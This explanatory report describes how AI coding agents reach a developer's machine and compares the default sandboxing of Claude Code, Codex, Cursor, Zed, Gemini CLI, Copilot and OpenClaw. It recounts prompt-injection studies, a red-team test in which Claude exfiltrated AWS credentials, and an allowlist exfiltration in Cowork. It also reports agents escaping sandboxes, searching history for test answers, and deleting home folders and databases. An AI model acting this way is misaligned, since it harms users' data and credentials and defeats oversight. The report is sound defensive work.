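# Why available security hardening goes unadopted in AI coding tools

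## What a coding agent can reach on a developer's machine, and how that reach can be limited

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads and edits files and runs commands to complete software tasks. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI run in a developer's terminal, while Cursor and GitHub Copilot offer the same ability in a code editor. A developer might ask in ordinary language why a test fails, and the agent then searches the project, changes the code and reruns the test.

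The commands that a coding agent runs have the same access to the computer as the developer, unless something confines them. Hardening means settings or techniques that limit the damage a faulty or hijacked program can do. Isolation is a form of hardening that confines a program to specified files, processes and network addresses, and the boundary it creates is called a sandbox. Operating systems have offered isolation for many years, but some leading agents ship with it turned off, and many developers never turn it on. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. Prasakis recruited the respondents through personal and university contacts and treats the figure as a signal rather than an estimate.

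### The loop between model and machine

A language model produces text and cannot run anything. Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026) explain in *From model to agent* that a model that "uses a tool" only proposes a call to it. A surrounding program, often called the harness, executes the call.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI handles a developer's request. The harness combines the request with its standing instructions and a list of tools, and sends this prompt to the model. The model returns either a closing message or a request for a tool call, such as running `ls` to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a closing message. One request from the developer can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

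Other agents differ mainly in detail. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source agents and found that seven use this plain cycle as their main structure. Every agent in the sample that lets the model choose which tools to use can read, search, edit and execute code. One does all four with a single tool, the command shell.

Because the model has no direct access to the machine, the harness can block a command before it starts, or the operating system can block particular operations while the command runs. The loop also has a built-in weakness, because file contents, web pages and command output enter the same prompt as the developer's request, and the model processes them all as text.

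### What a command inherits from the developer

Desktop operating systems attach most permissions to user accounts. They stop one user from reading another's files but do much less to separate programs run by the same user. A command started by the harness therefore runs under the developer's account, as does every process that command starts. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* describes agents as running tools "with the same permissions and entitlements as the user".

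A coding agent can reach the developer's whole home directory, including projects unrelated to the task and files that other programs run automatically. A line added to `~/.zshrc`, a shell start-up file, runs whenever the developer next opens a terminal. A doctored copy of Python in `~/.local/bin` can run the next time somebody types `python`.

These files include credentials, many of them in plain text. NVIDIA lists API keys in environment variables, cloud credentials in `~/.aws`, access tokens in `.env` files, and SSH keys, which the developer uses to log in to other machines. The command can also contact any address that the laptop can, which may include a company's internal servers and services running on the laptop itself.

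Cloud permissions extend an agent's reach furthest. A key carries the rights of the account behind it, so if a developer's key can delete a production database, any command that reads the key can delete the database too. An attacker who copies the key can use it from elsewhere until someone revokes it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that agents inside the company now routinely have enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have ruled out a year earlier.

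### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic sorts the causes of dangerous agent actions into overeager behavior, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. In March 2026 it reported that it did not see misaligned models in practice. Malicious packages also belong on the list, and they require no error by the model.

An agent might make an honest mistake, such as running a cleanup command on a database that it thinks is a test copy but that the whole team shares. An overeager agent, by contrast, understands the task but goes beyond what the user asked in order to finish it. Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox to complete a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. More capable models make fewer plain errors but are also better at finding ways around restrictions, so they don't clearly remove this risk.

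Prompt injection is an attempt to redirect an agent by hiding instructions in content it reads. Its success rate has changed considerably in a short time. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) reports tests on 2025 versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The researchers planted instructions in a rule file, which tells the assistant about a project's conventions, then gave the assistant a normal coding task and recorded the commands it ran. Across 314 malicious payloads, success rates ranged from 41% to 84%.

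*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) collected 43 real attacks hidden on the code-hosting site GitHub and replayed them against five current models with mock tools. Four models never carried out an injected instruction. The fifth, a small and fast one, did so in about one in five cases. The two studies used different attacks, so their results can't be used to calculate a rate of improvement, though they show clearly enough that resistance has improved. Agents remain exposed because small, fast models are the natural choice for processing every new bug report, and because attackers can keep trying. According to Anthropic, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan succeeded about 0.1% of the time on the first attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adapted attempts.

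A planted instruction can also arrive through the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee by email to paste a prompt into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt asked the agent to read `~/.aws/credentials`, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. The request came from the user, whom the agent was supposed to obey, so a model or classifier had little to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network connections would have stopped the attack.

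Software projects download much of their code from public registries, and a malicious package can include a script that runs during installation. Developers already took this risk when installing packages by hand, but agents take it more often. Wang and Zheng (2026) note in *Sandlock* that one task may run package installations, tests and downloads dozens of times a minute. Agents have also added a variant of this risk, because a model can invent a plausible package name that an attacker can then register.

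### Isolation techniques, from process rules to virtual machines

A program must use a system call to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a network connection. Isolation works at or below that level, so it applies whatever caused the request, and it covers every process that a command starts. NVIDIA points out that when a harness only checks the text of a command, it has no view of what the resulting subprocesses do after it approves the command. Checking the text of `npm test`, for example, doesn't cover the processes that the command starts.

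The lightest techniques apply rules to one process and its descendants. macOS has included Seatbelt for this purpose since 2007. The kernel checks file and network operations against a profile that the launching program supplies. Linux divides the work among several mechanisms, the oldest of which is seccomp, introduced in 2005 and extended with programmable filters in 2012. Seccomp lets a process give up system calls it does not need. A seccomp filter can check which call a program makes but not the file name passed to it, so it can block mounting a disk but cannot, on its own, protect a particular folder.

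Landlock covers that case with rules that name the paths a process may read or write. Newer versions add rules for TCP ports and for signals to other processes. The kernel enforces the rules, and users can apply them without administrator rights. Landlock was public by 2017 and entered the Linux kernel in 2021, but the full set of rules that Wang and Zheng rely on needs Linux 6.12, from late 2024.

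Bubblewrap, a small launcher from 2016, instead uses namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a process a private view of the system. A command run this way can access only the folders that the launcher has mounted, some of them read-only. The launcher can also give the command a network namespace with no outside connection.

With all of these tools, the command still shares the host's kernel and can read any file that the rules allow. Claude Code, for example, builds its sandbox on Seatbelt and bubblewrap. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that a sandboxed command can by default write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds, and has no direct network access. But it can read most of the machine, including `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws/credentials`, and it inherits any secrets in Claude Code's environment variables.

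The boundary also covers only shell commands. Claude Code's own file tools run outside it, as do local MCP servers, helper programs that give an agent extra tools. Bolin describes a similar limit in Codex, where the sandbox covers the shell tool but tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own restrictions. According to Anthropic, putting everything behind one boundary requires running the entire agent process inside a sandbox or container.

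A container packages a program with its own set of files, so the developer's home directory is absent unless somebody mounts it. Docker made containers common from 2013. The host's kernel isolates them with namespaces, limits on memory and processes, and a seccomp filter. Docker's default filter blocks 44 of more than 300 system calls. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) rechecked that 2017 figure in *AI Code Sandboxes* and found it still correct. Stricter settings exist but have mostly remained optional. Containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw that an ordinary program can trigger can generally be triggered from inside a container too.

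gVisor, which Google released in 2018, puts a second kernel in between. This component, the Sentry, reimplements much of Linux as an ordinary program. It answers most system calls from the sandboxed code itself and makes a narrower set of calls to the real kernel, 84 at most in the version that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested. The host's kernel remains shared, but the code inside no longer addresses it directly.

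A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The processor's virtualization features separate its memory from the host's, and a program on the host, called the virtual machine monitor, supplies a virtual disk and network card. Amazon released Firecracker, a widely used monitor, in 2018 and uses it to run customers' code in its Lambda service. To reach the host, hostile code has to find a flaw in the monitor or in the host features it relies on. The microVM still shares the host's hardware and any folders and network routes the user connects.

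Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested five sandbox products with default settings on one Linux server. They tried 28 ways to read identifying details of the host, such as its memory size or disk serial numbers, and checked whether code inside each sandbox could reach 14 kernel features that have been used in attacks.

| Product and engine | Type | Kernel that the code sees | Host details disclosed, of 28 | Risky features reachable, of 14 |
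|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytona (runc) | Container | The host's | 10 | 11 |
| gVisor (runsc) | User-space kernel | The Sentry | 2 | 5 |
| Arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor) | microVM | Its own | 1 | 12 |
| Microsandbox (libkrun) | microVM | Its own | 0 | 11 |
| E2B (Firecracker) | microVM | Its own | 0 | 7 |

Unlike the disclosure column, the last column does not follow the expected order, partly because of the products rather than the techniques they use. Daytona runs its containers in a privileged mode that switches off Docker's default filter, and Arrakis leaves the host's virtualization interface open to code inside the virtual machine. Code that can reach a feature also may not be able to exploit it. Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to give an overall ranking for such reasons. Prasakis accepts that containers are weaker than microVMs but thinks Seatbelt is hard to rank without first specifying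 the kind of attack.

The usual ranking of sandboxes, which NVIDIA also gives, puts tools that share the host's kernel at the bottom, gVisor in the middle and full virtualization at the top. It ranks protection against attacks on the kernel, not protection of files that the user has chosen to expose. If a microVM has the home directory mounted, an SSH key stored there is no safer than it would be without a sandbox.

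Every technique described here predates the agents. The earliest of the 13 agents in Rombaut's study dates from June 2023, two years after the newest technique, Landlock, entered the Linux kernel. Age helps in security because attackers and defenders have had time to find the flaws. Anthropic reports that seccomp, gVisor and the virtual machine layer have been dependable across its products, but that a network filter it wrote itself failed.

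### Why files and network connections both need limits

A sandbox that restricts only file access or only network access tends to leave both exposed. If a command can read the disk and use the network freely, it can send out an SSH key without writing a single file. If it has no network access but can write anywhere, it can add a line to `~/.zshrc`, which the developer's next terminal window will run outside the sandbox, with network access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) gives this as the reason for restricting both.

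Some files that are dangerous for an agent to change are inside the project folder, where it needs write access. The version-control system Git runs scripts from a project's `.git/hooks` folder, and agents load their own settings from project files. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks writes to such paths even inside the project, and users cannot exempt individual paths.

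Network limits usually work through a proxy. On Linux, Claude Code runs the command in a network namespace with no outside connection. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. The proxy runs outside the sandbox and checks each requested host name against an allowlist of permitted hosts. By default, it does not inspect encrypted traffic. A broad entry such as `github.com`, where anyone can open an account, leaves a way to send data out.

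Anthropic learned from an outside report about Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, that files can be stolen through an address on the allowlist. The allowlist had to include Anthropic's own servers. A planted file contained hidden instructions and an attacker's API key, which Claude used to upload the user's files to the attacker's account on those servers. The proxy let the upload through because its destination was on the allowlist. Anthropic now regards an allowlist entry as permission to use every function available at that address. Wang and Zheng likewise call allowlists of addresses and ports necessary but not sufficient, and their tool can also restrict which web paths and types of request a command may use.

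### One package installation under four set-ups

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a date-formatting library to a JavaScript project. The agent runs `npm install`, and one of the packages it downloads belongs to an attacker. The package's installation script tries to read `~/.aws/credentials`, send the contents to the attacker's server, and add a line to `~/.zshrc` so it runs again later.

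Without a sandbox, these actions all succeed, because the kernel checks the permissions of the developer's account, which is allowed to read the file, open the connection and edit the start-up script. This can happen without any mistake by the model, which proposed an ordinary command and may well get back an ordinary installation log.

If writes are limited to the project folder, the installation still succeeds, because npm puts downloaded code in a subfolder named `node_modules`. The script's change to `~/.zshrc` fails, so it can't use that file to run again later. But the script can still read the credential and send it to the attacker within seconds.

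With network limits in place and the npm registry on the allowlist, the script can still read the credential file under Claude Code's default rules, but it has no direct route to the attacker's server. Depending on the settings, the proxy either refuses the connection or refers it to the user or a second model for a decision. If the connection is refused, this simple form of the theft fails. A more careful attacker might try the registry instead. It accepts uploads as well as downloads, so a script carrying the attacker's own publishing token could in principle post the key there as a package, much as the planted file did in the Cowork case.

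Blocking the read removes that possibility. Claude Code has a setting that does this, but Anthropic provides no built-in list of credential files, so the developer has to name each one. The same setting can instead give the command a placeholder credential, which the proxy replaces with the real one only in requests to approved hosts. Xu and colleagues describe a similar substitution in OpenAI's hosted containers.

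In a microVM with only the project folder mounted, the script finds no `~/.aws/credentials` file. It can edit `~/.zshrc`, but only the virtual machine's copy, which the developer's terminal never reads. A container with the same single folder mounted would protect equally well against this script, because the credentials would be missing there too. The microVM's separate kernel matters if the script also attacks the kernel, because a successful attack would give it control of the virtual machine but not the laptop. Anthropic designed Cowork in a similar way. The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain, and the virtual machine receives a token with narrower rights that Anthropic can revoke separately.

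The project remains exposed in all of these set-ups, including its source code and any `.env` file in the folder. The attacker's package is also still in `node_modules`, so if the developer later starts the application from an ordinary terminal, the package's code runs on the host with the developer's full access.

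## What the main coding agents ship with by default

The product's default determines which of those four set-ups a developer starts with. Codex, Cursor and Zed run the agent's shell commands in a sandbox by default. Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot in VS Code and OpenClaw leave the sandbox off but offer it as an option, using much the same operating-system features.

The defaults below apply to agents that run on the developer's own machine. OpenAI and Cursor also run agents on remote servers, where each agent has its own container or machine. Makers often change their local defaults, so the descriptions include dates where the makers give them.

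### Claude Code: from approval prompts to automated review

Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 with approval prompts as its main protection. The agent could read files freely but needed the user's approval each time it changed a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Anthropic thought this would work because the users were developers, who understand shell commands such as `rm -rf` and already install untrusted packages several times a week. Within weeks it saw approval fatigue, meaning that users paid less attention to prompts as they answered more of them.

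In October 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, built on Seatbelt and bubblewrap, but developers had to turn it on themselves, and those who didn't still got approval prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), every file write and shell command still needed approval by default in March 2026.

That announcement, on 24 March, introduced auto mode, Anthropic's name for automated review, in which a second model allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. It started as a research preview on the Team plan and reached all users on 10 July. Anthropic then made it the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Enterprise customers, and developers who use the models through an API or a cloud provider, still had to opt in. Anyone who had pinned a different default kept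 it.

By December, the default permission mode no longer depended on the user's plan. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions from version 2.1.283 onward. Users and administrators can still choose another mode.

Anthropic's documentation of December 2026 still describes the sandbox as "off by default". Developers can turn it on by typing `/sandbox` or changing a settings file.

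Auto mode and the sandbox are independent settings. Auto mode controls whether a command runs, and the sandbox limits what the command can reach while running. By default, a command approved by the reviewing model has the developer's full access, as a command approved by hand did in 2025. In Anthropic's tests, auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than human reviewers did, but it can still approve an `npm install` that runs a harmful script, because the command looks safe and the package containing the script hasn't been downloaded when the model reviews it.

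Anthropic describes auto mode as a way to compensate when limits on the agent's environment are unavailable. These limits are usually available on macOS and Linux, and Claude Code supports them.

### What Claude Code's sandbox leaves open

A developer who turns on the sandbox still has to list each credential file it should hide, and the sandbox hides those files only from shell commands. If the developer blocks sandboxed commands from reading `~/.aws`, the command `cat ~/.aws/credentials` fails. But Anthropic warns that this rule does not stop Claude Code's built-in Read tool, which opens files without using the shell. The sandbox's list of allowed domains also doesn't limit WebFetch, the tool that retrieves web pages.

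Both tools instead follow permission rules, a separate list that the harness checks. To keep the agent away from one credential file, the developer has to write the prohibition twice, once for the operating system to enforce and once for the harness. A more recent setting, also optional, can restrict file reads through both. When a developer turns it on, Anthropic explains, Claude Code asks before running any shell command that it recognizes as reading files outside the working folders, even in bypass mode, where the agent otherwise acts without approval prompts or other checks. If the command runs inside the sandbox, the sandbox can enforce the limit itself.

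Hooks, which are commands that Claude Code starts automatically at set points in its work, also run outside the sandbox with the developer's full access. So do local MCP servers, the language servers that analyze code, and small helpers such as the status line command. A local MCP server connected to a company database therefore keeps that connection even under the strictest sandbox settings.

Hooks are little known but important, because a project's own files can define them. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer cloned a repository to review someone's changes, and a hook in the repository's settings file ran before Claude Code asked whether to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before processing such files.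 A developer who trusts the folder still gives its hooks full access, with or without the sandbox.

Claude Code also runs some shell commands outside the sandbox. These include anything on a list of excluded commands and, in most sessions, commands that the user types after an exclamation mark. Claude can also ask to run a command without the sandbox, unless the developer has chosen a strict mode that removes this option. Anthropic acknowledges this weakness. A program outside the sandbox decides whether to apply it to each command, and a persuasive planted instruction or a tired user's approval can lead that program to make an exception.

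On Windows, Claude Code's sandbox works only inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux within Windows. When started natively on Windows, Claude Code runs every command without a sandbox.

The sandbox is still useful despite these gaps. It covers the malicious installation script in the earlier example, because that script runs as a child process of a shell command. The gaps matter more when the model itself misbehaves, through prompt injection or overeagerness, because it can then use a tool that the sandbox does not cover.

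### Claude Cowork, where the same company made isolation compulsory

Anthropic made the opposite choice for Claude Cowork, its office-work agent. Cowork also runs on the user's computer and executes shell commands, but Anthropic did not expect its users to understand those commands. One of Anthropic's examples is `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file whose name ends in `.tmp`. Anthropic concluded that the boundary should be absolute and always on when the typical user lacks the expertise to judge an exception.

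The first version of Cowork therefore ran entirely inside a virtual machine, using Apple's virtualization software on macOS and Microsoft's on Windows. The virtual machine can access only the host folder the user chooses to share and a `.claude` settings folder. Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or writable with deletion blocked.

No program outside this virtual machine could grant an exception, which removed the weakness that Anthropic acknowledges in Claude Code. But when the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork could not respond at all, even to help with the problem. So Anthropic moved the agent's loop to the host and kept running code inside the virtual machine, which it believes had minimal effect on security. It also moved local MCP servers to the host, partly because some of them have to work with programs there, such as databases.

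Cowork shows that Anthropic can ship always-on isolation for both Windows and macOS. Anthropic's reason for treating developers differently assumed that they would read each command. That reason has weakened since 2025, because under auto mode a model now does most of the reading. Expertise also doesn't help much in judging an ordinary-looking command such as `npm install`. A better argument for the difference is that a coding agent needs access to far more of the machine than Cowork does, including compilers, package caches and local servers, so confining it disrupts more of the user's work.

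### Codex: a sandbox first, except on Windows

OpenAI's Codex relies mainly on a sandbox and uses prompts for exceptions. By default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands run without a prompt and can write to the project folder and temporary folders, but they have no network access. Codex requests approval when a command needs to edit files elsewhere or use the network. These requests go to the user unless someone has turned on automated review. If the user refuses or is away, the sandbox stays in place.

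Codex recommends this arrangement for folders under version control and a read-only mode for other folders, where a bad edit is harder to undo. Even in a writable project, the `.git` folder and the agent's own settings folders stay read-only. Codex's web search normally uses an index of pages that OpenAI maintains, which reduces the agent's exposure to instructions planted on live websites.

*OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) already described the same limits on writing and network access in December 2025. At that time, Codex used Seatbelt on macOS and Landlock with seccomp on Linux. By May 2026, it had switched to bubblewrap with seccomp on Linux. OpenAI's *Sandbox* advises Linux users to install bubblewrap. If they don't, Codex tries a bundled substitute, which fails on systems that stop ordinary users from creating namespaces. Codex displays a warning when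 this happens.

Codex, like Claude Code, lets sandboxed commands read files almost anywhere by default. A developer can configure Codex to make chosen files unreadable. With the network off, a script that reads `~/.aws/credentials` cannot send the contents out directly. But `npm install` needs the network to fetch packages, so Codex asks for approval, and a developer who agrees also gives the packages' installation scripts network access. OpenAI offers a proxy that can restrict this traffic to listed domains, but it is off by default.

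OpenAI's Codex still had no sandbox on Windows when Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, as Wiesen recounts in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. Users had to either approve nearly every command, including commands that only read files, or choose Full Access mode, which had no prompts or restrictions. macOS and Linux had ready-made tools for confining a command and its child processes. OpenAI examined three of Windows's own isolation features and rejected them all.

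AppContainer, the native Windows sandbox, suits applications that can list in advance what they need to access. Codex can't, because it runs whatever shells, compilers and package managers a task calls for.

Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine with a fresh desktop, would have run almost any software behind a stronger boundary. But Codex has to work with the developer's existing project and tools, which a fresh desktop lacks. Windows Home also doesn't include Windows Sandbox.

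The last candidate, Mandatory Integrity Control, assigns each program and file a trust level and stops low-trust programs from changing higher-trust files. OpenAI could have run the agent's commands at the low level and marked the project folder as low-trust too, but every other low-trust program on the computer could then have written to the folder.

OpenAI instead built a sandbox from ordinary Windows permissions. Windows gives each user and group a security identifier, and each file has a list of the identifiers that may read or change it. The first prototype created an identifier that didn't belong to any person. It gave this identifier permission to write in the project folder, but denied it that permission in the `.git` folder and the agent's settings folders.

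Codex then started each command with a write-restricted token. Windows allows a write under such a token only if the developer's account and at least one identifier on a short list attached to the token both have permission to change the file. A command could therefore change files in the project but not most of the other files the developer could change.

This prototype needed no administrator rights, but it could not reliably block the network. It set environment variables that directed web traffic to a dead address, and placed dummy versions of `ssh` where a command would find them before the real ones. This blocked Git and package installers, but a program that ignored the variables or opened its own connection could still reach the network. Wiesen calls the protection "advisory" and notes that OpenAI did not design it to withstand hostile code.

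Windows Firewall could have enforced a proper block, but it could not distinguish the agent's commands from the developer's own programs while both ran under the same account. A rule against `python.exe`, for example, would have blocked network access for all of the developer's Python programs. The redesign therefore creates two additional user accounts, and the firewall blocks all outbound traffic from one of them. A small helper program starts under the appropriate account and launches the command with a restricted token.

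The new design needs administrator rights during setup. It runs sandboxed commands under new Windows accounts, which by default cannot read the developer's profile folder, where credentials often sit. OpenAI wanted these commands to have the same read access as the developer, since simple file reads would otherwise fail, so setup grants the new accounts permission to read the folder.

By May 2026, OpenAI listed both versions of the sandbox as settings for native Windows, calling the first "unelevated" and the second "elevated". Developers who lack administrator rights, as many do on company laptops, cannot set up the stronger "elevated" version without help. Codex uses the Linux sandbox when it runs inside WSL2.

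### Cursor and Zed: isolation added later, then turned on

Cursor first used allowlists of commands that the agent could run without asking, but users made them too broad. Allowing `zsh`, a shell, in effect allows everything, and even a harmless-looking command such as `find` can start other programs. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* gives this as the reason for adding a sandbox in version 2.0, released in October 2025. The sandbox worked only on macOS, for individual subscribers with the "Run in Sandbox" setting active, and was not yet available to Team and Enterprise customers. Sandboxed commands could write to the project and the `/tmp` folder, and had no network access.

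In February 2026 Cursor described its sandboxes for macOS, Linux and Windows. According to Cursor's *Terminal*, commands run in a sandbox by default on all three, although the Windows version requires WSL2.

On 29 May 2026, Cursor released Auto-review, its current recommended default. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, commands on the user's allowlist run immediately. Other shell commands run in the sandbox if they can work within its limits. A command that can't, perhaps because it has to write outside the project, goes to a classifier, a small model that decides whether to allow it. If a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent can rerun it outside, and the classifier reviews the rerun. Auto-review thus combines a sandbox and a classifier, which Claude Code offers as separate options.

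A company can lose this combination by accident. Auto-review's classifier relies on small models that Cursor manages, and an administrator who blocks one of them, Claude 4.5 Haiku, may disable Auto-review for the whole team. Members then use Allowlist mode, where the sandbox is optional.

Cursor has loosened its network rules since version 2.0. By default, sandboxed commands can now contact nearly 100 preapproved domains, mostly package registries and developer sites, so `npm install` can run inside the sandbox without asking for approval. The list also includes `github.com` and wildcard entries for Google's and Cloudflare's cloud services, which cover storage anyone can rent. A malicious script could in principle send a stolen key to an attacker's account at one of these domains. Developers can restrict the list to domains they choose.

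The script could also find the key easily, because by default the agent and its sandboxed commands can read files outside the project. On 1 October 2026 Cursor added a stricter setting. When it is on, the agent asks before reading a file outside the project, and sandboxed commands on macOS and Linux can read only the project, approved paths and the system files that common tools need. Administrators on Enterprise plans can require the setting for their teams.

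Zed, a code editor with its own agent, turned sandboxing on for all users during 2026, starting with release 1.14. Commands cannot write outside the project, change the `.git` folder or use the network without permission, but they can read most of the disk.

Zed's sandbox applies its limits on network addresses to the agent's tool for fetching web pages, which Claude Code's sandbox does not cover. Zed's sandbox does not cover the agent's file-editing tool, MCP servers or language servers. It also applies only to Zed's own agent, so a developer who runs another company's agent within Zed gets whatever protection that agent provides.

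On some machines the default doesn't take effect. Zed's *Sandboxing* explains that on Linux, if bubblewrap is missing or cannot create a sandbox, Zed may run the command without one and attach a warning to the output. On Windows the sandbox requires WSL, without which the command runs in an ordinary Windows shell. Zed also warns that when a project is stored on the Windows drive rather than in WSL's own file system, it cannot guarantee that the folder the command can write to is the one the user approved, because something may have replaced that folder after the approval. Zed's engineers have not managed to exploit this weakness, and they advise keeping the sandbox on.

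### Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw: isolation as an option

In Gemini CLI, Google's agent for the terminal, "Sandboxing is disabled by default", according to Google's *Gemini CLI configuration* as of August 2026. The agent asks for approval of tool calls instead. A newer kind of sandbox, which confines individual tools rather than the whole program, is also off by default.

Gemini CLI turns its sandbox on by default when the user starts it with `--yolo`, the bypass mode that removes approval prompts. Codex's `--yolo` option and Cursor's Run Everything mode remove both the prompts and the sandbox. Anthropic recommends Claude Code's bypass mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines, which users have to provide themselves.

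Once a user turns on Gemini CLI's sandbox, the protection depends heavily on the method and profile. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* lists methods from Seatbelt to gVisor. The default Seatbelt profile on macOS allows writes only inside the project folder but permits broad reading and unrestricted network access. This matches the second set-up in the package installation example, where the script could not alter `~/.zshrc` but could still steal the key. Users can select stricter profiles by name. With Docker, the sandbox contains the project folder and whatever else the user mounts.

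Google's native Windows sandbox uses the integrity levels that OpenAI rejected. It marks the files and folders it needs to write to as low-trust, and Google warns that they stay marked after the session ends, though the user can reset them by hand. However, OpenAI was choosing a default for every Windows user, while Google was choosing an option that few may turn on.

GitHub Copilot works inside VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. In August 2026, VS Code's *AI settings reference* listed the sandbox for agent commands as off by default, in preview, and available only on macOS and Linux. The agent asks the user to approve some actions and runs others automatically if VS Code's rules or the user's saved approvals allow them.

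GitHub (2026) opened a public preview of local sandboxes for Copilot on macOS, Linux and Windows on 2 June. Individual users have to turn them on, but companies can enforce them on employees' machines through management tools such as Microsoft Intune. On Windows, the sandboxes require a recent release of Windows 11, according to GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*.

In August, the settings offered two levels of isolation, one that blocked the network and one that left it open. By December, the Copilot sandbox in VS Code left the network open unless the user configured network access separately, according to VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*. The built-in file tools run outside the sandbox, as they do in Claude Code. VS Code's security guide advises developers to turn on sandboxing wherever their system supports it, but it is off by default.

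OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people use for many tasks, including coding. Its sandbox was off by default, according to its July 2026 documentation. When turned on, the sandbox is among the strictest described here. Commands run in a Docker container with no network, a read-only system and a separate workspace instead of the user's files. If the user mounts extra folders, OpenClaw blocks common locations for credentials, including `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws`.

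OpenClaw's sandbox takes some effort to set up. Anyone who installed OpenClaw through npm must first build the container image with Docker. The basic image does not include Node, which JavaScript projects need, and package installation fails until the user allows network access and relaxes other limits.

### The defaults side by side

The table's columns on network access and credential files describe each sandbox's default settings once it is on. If a product's sandbox is off by default, neither limit applies until the user turns it on. Blocking the network is more common than hiding credentials, and none of the three coding agents that isolate by default stops a sandboxed command from reading the developer's keys.

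| Product | Sandbox by default | Network inside the sandbox | Credential files inside the sandbox | Sandbox on Windows | Documentation checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | On | Blocked | Readable | Native, or in WSL2 | May and June 2026 |
| Cursor | On in the recommended mode | Nearly 100 domains allowed | Readable | In WSL2 | November 2026 |
| Zed | On | Blocked | Readable | In WSL | Release 1.14 onward |
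| Claude Code | Off | Through a proxy, with no domains allowed in advance | Readable | In WSL2 | December 2026 |
| Gemini CLI | Off, except in bypass mode | Open with Seatbelt on macOS | Readable with Seatbelt; absent from a container unless mounted | Native | August 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | Off | Open | Depends on the file rules in force | None listed for VS Code in August; GitHub's preview covers Windows 11 | August and December 2026 |
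| OpenClaw | Off | Blocked | Absent | Not specified | July 2026 |
| Claude Cowork (office work) | On, as a virtual machine | Allowlist | Absent unless in the shared folder | Native | 2026 |

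## What isolation would have prevented in recorded incidents

A local sandbox would have stopped most of the damage in one of seven incidents from 2025 and 2026, when Claude Code deleted users' home folders. It could have reduced the damage from malicious Nx packages that stole credentials. It would have changed little in the other five, including the most expensive one, the theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

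A local sandbox here means one that runs on the developer's machine, allows writes only in the project folder and limits network connections to approved addresses. Codex and Claude Code provide roughly this when their sandboxes are on. Credential files stay readable unless the developer hides them.

| Incident | Loss | Who bore it | Effect of a local sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code deletes home folders, October and December 2025 | Personal files | The users | Would have stopped it outside the project folder |
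| Claude Cowork deletes family photos, early 2026 | 15,000 to 27,000 files, later recovered | The user's family | None, because Cowork already had one and could write to the folder |
| Malicious Nx packages, August 2025 | Over 2,000 credentials, then thousands of private code repositories | Developers and their employers | Could have reduced it if an agent ran the installation |
| Tampered Amazon Q extension, July 2025 | Nothing, because the code failed | AWS, which had to replace the release | None on the outcome |
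| Replit's agent deletes a live database, July 2025 | About 2,400 records, later recovered | The customer | None |
| Amazon's Kiro deletes a cloud environment, December 2025 | A 13-hour outage | AWS and its customers | None |
| Binance theft, October 2026 | About $6.3 billion, part of it later frozen | Binance | None from a coding agent's sandbox |

### Files deleted on the user's own machine

Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* (2026) describes two cases in which Claude Code deleted a home folder. Docker sells sandboxes, so it has an interest in such stories, but it is relaying the users' own posts.

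In October 2025 the developer Mike Wolak reported that Claude Code had run a recursive delete command from the top of the file system on a Linux installation within Windows. Claude Code then relied on approval prompts, which did not prevent the loss even though Wolak had not turned on bypass mode. The log contained thousands of "Permission denied" messages for folders such as `/bin` and `/etc`, which were protected because they belonged to the system. Linux permissions did allow the command to delete all the files Wolak owned. A sandbox would also have blocked deletions in his home folder.

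In December a Reddit user asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old project. The agent's delete command named three project folders and then `~/`, the shell's shorthand for the home folder. The user lost the desktop, the documents and the keychain that stores passwords on a Mac, and could not recover them. Anthropic had already released an optional sandbox for Claude Code, which would have blocked the deletion outside the folders the agent was allowed to write to. The agent could still have deleted the project, but a developer can usually restore that from a copy on GitHub.

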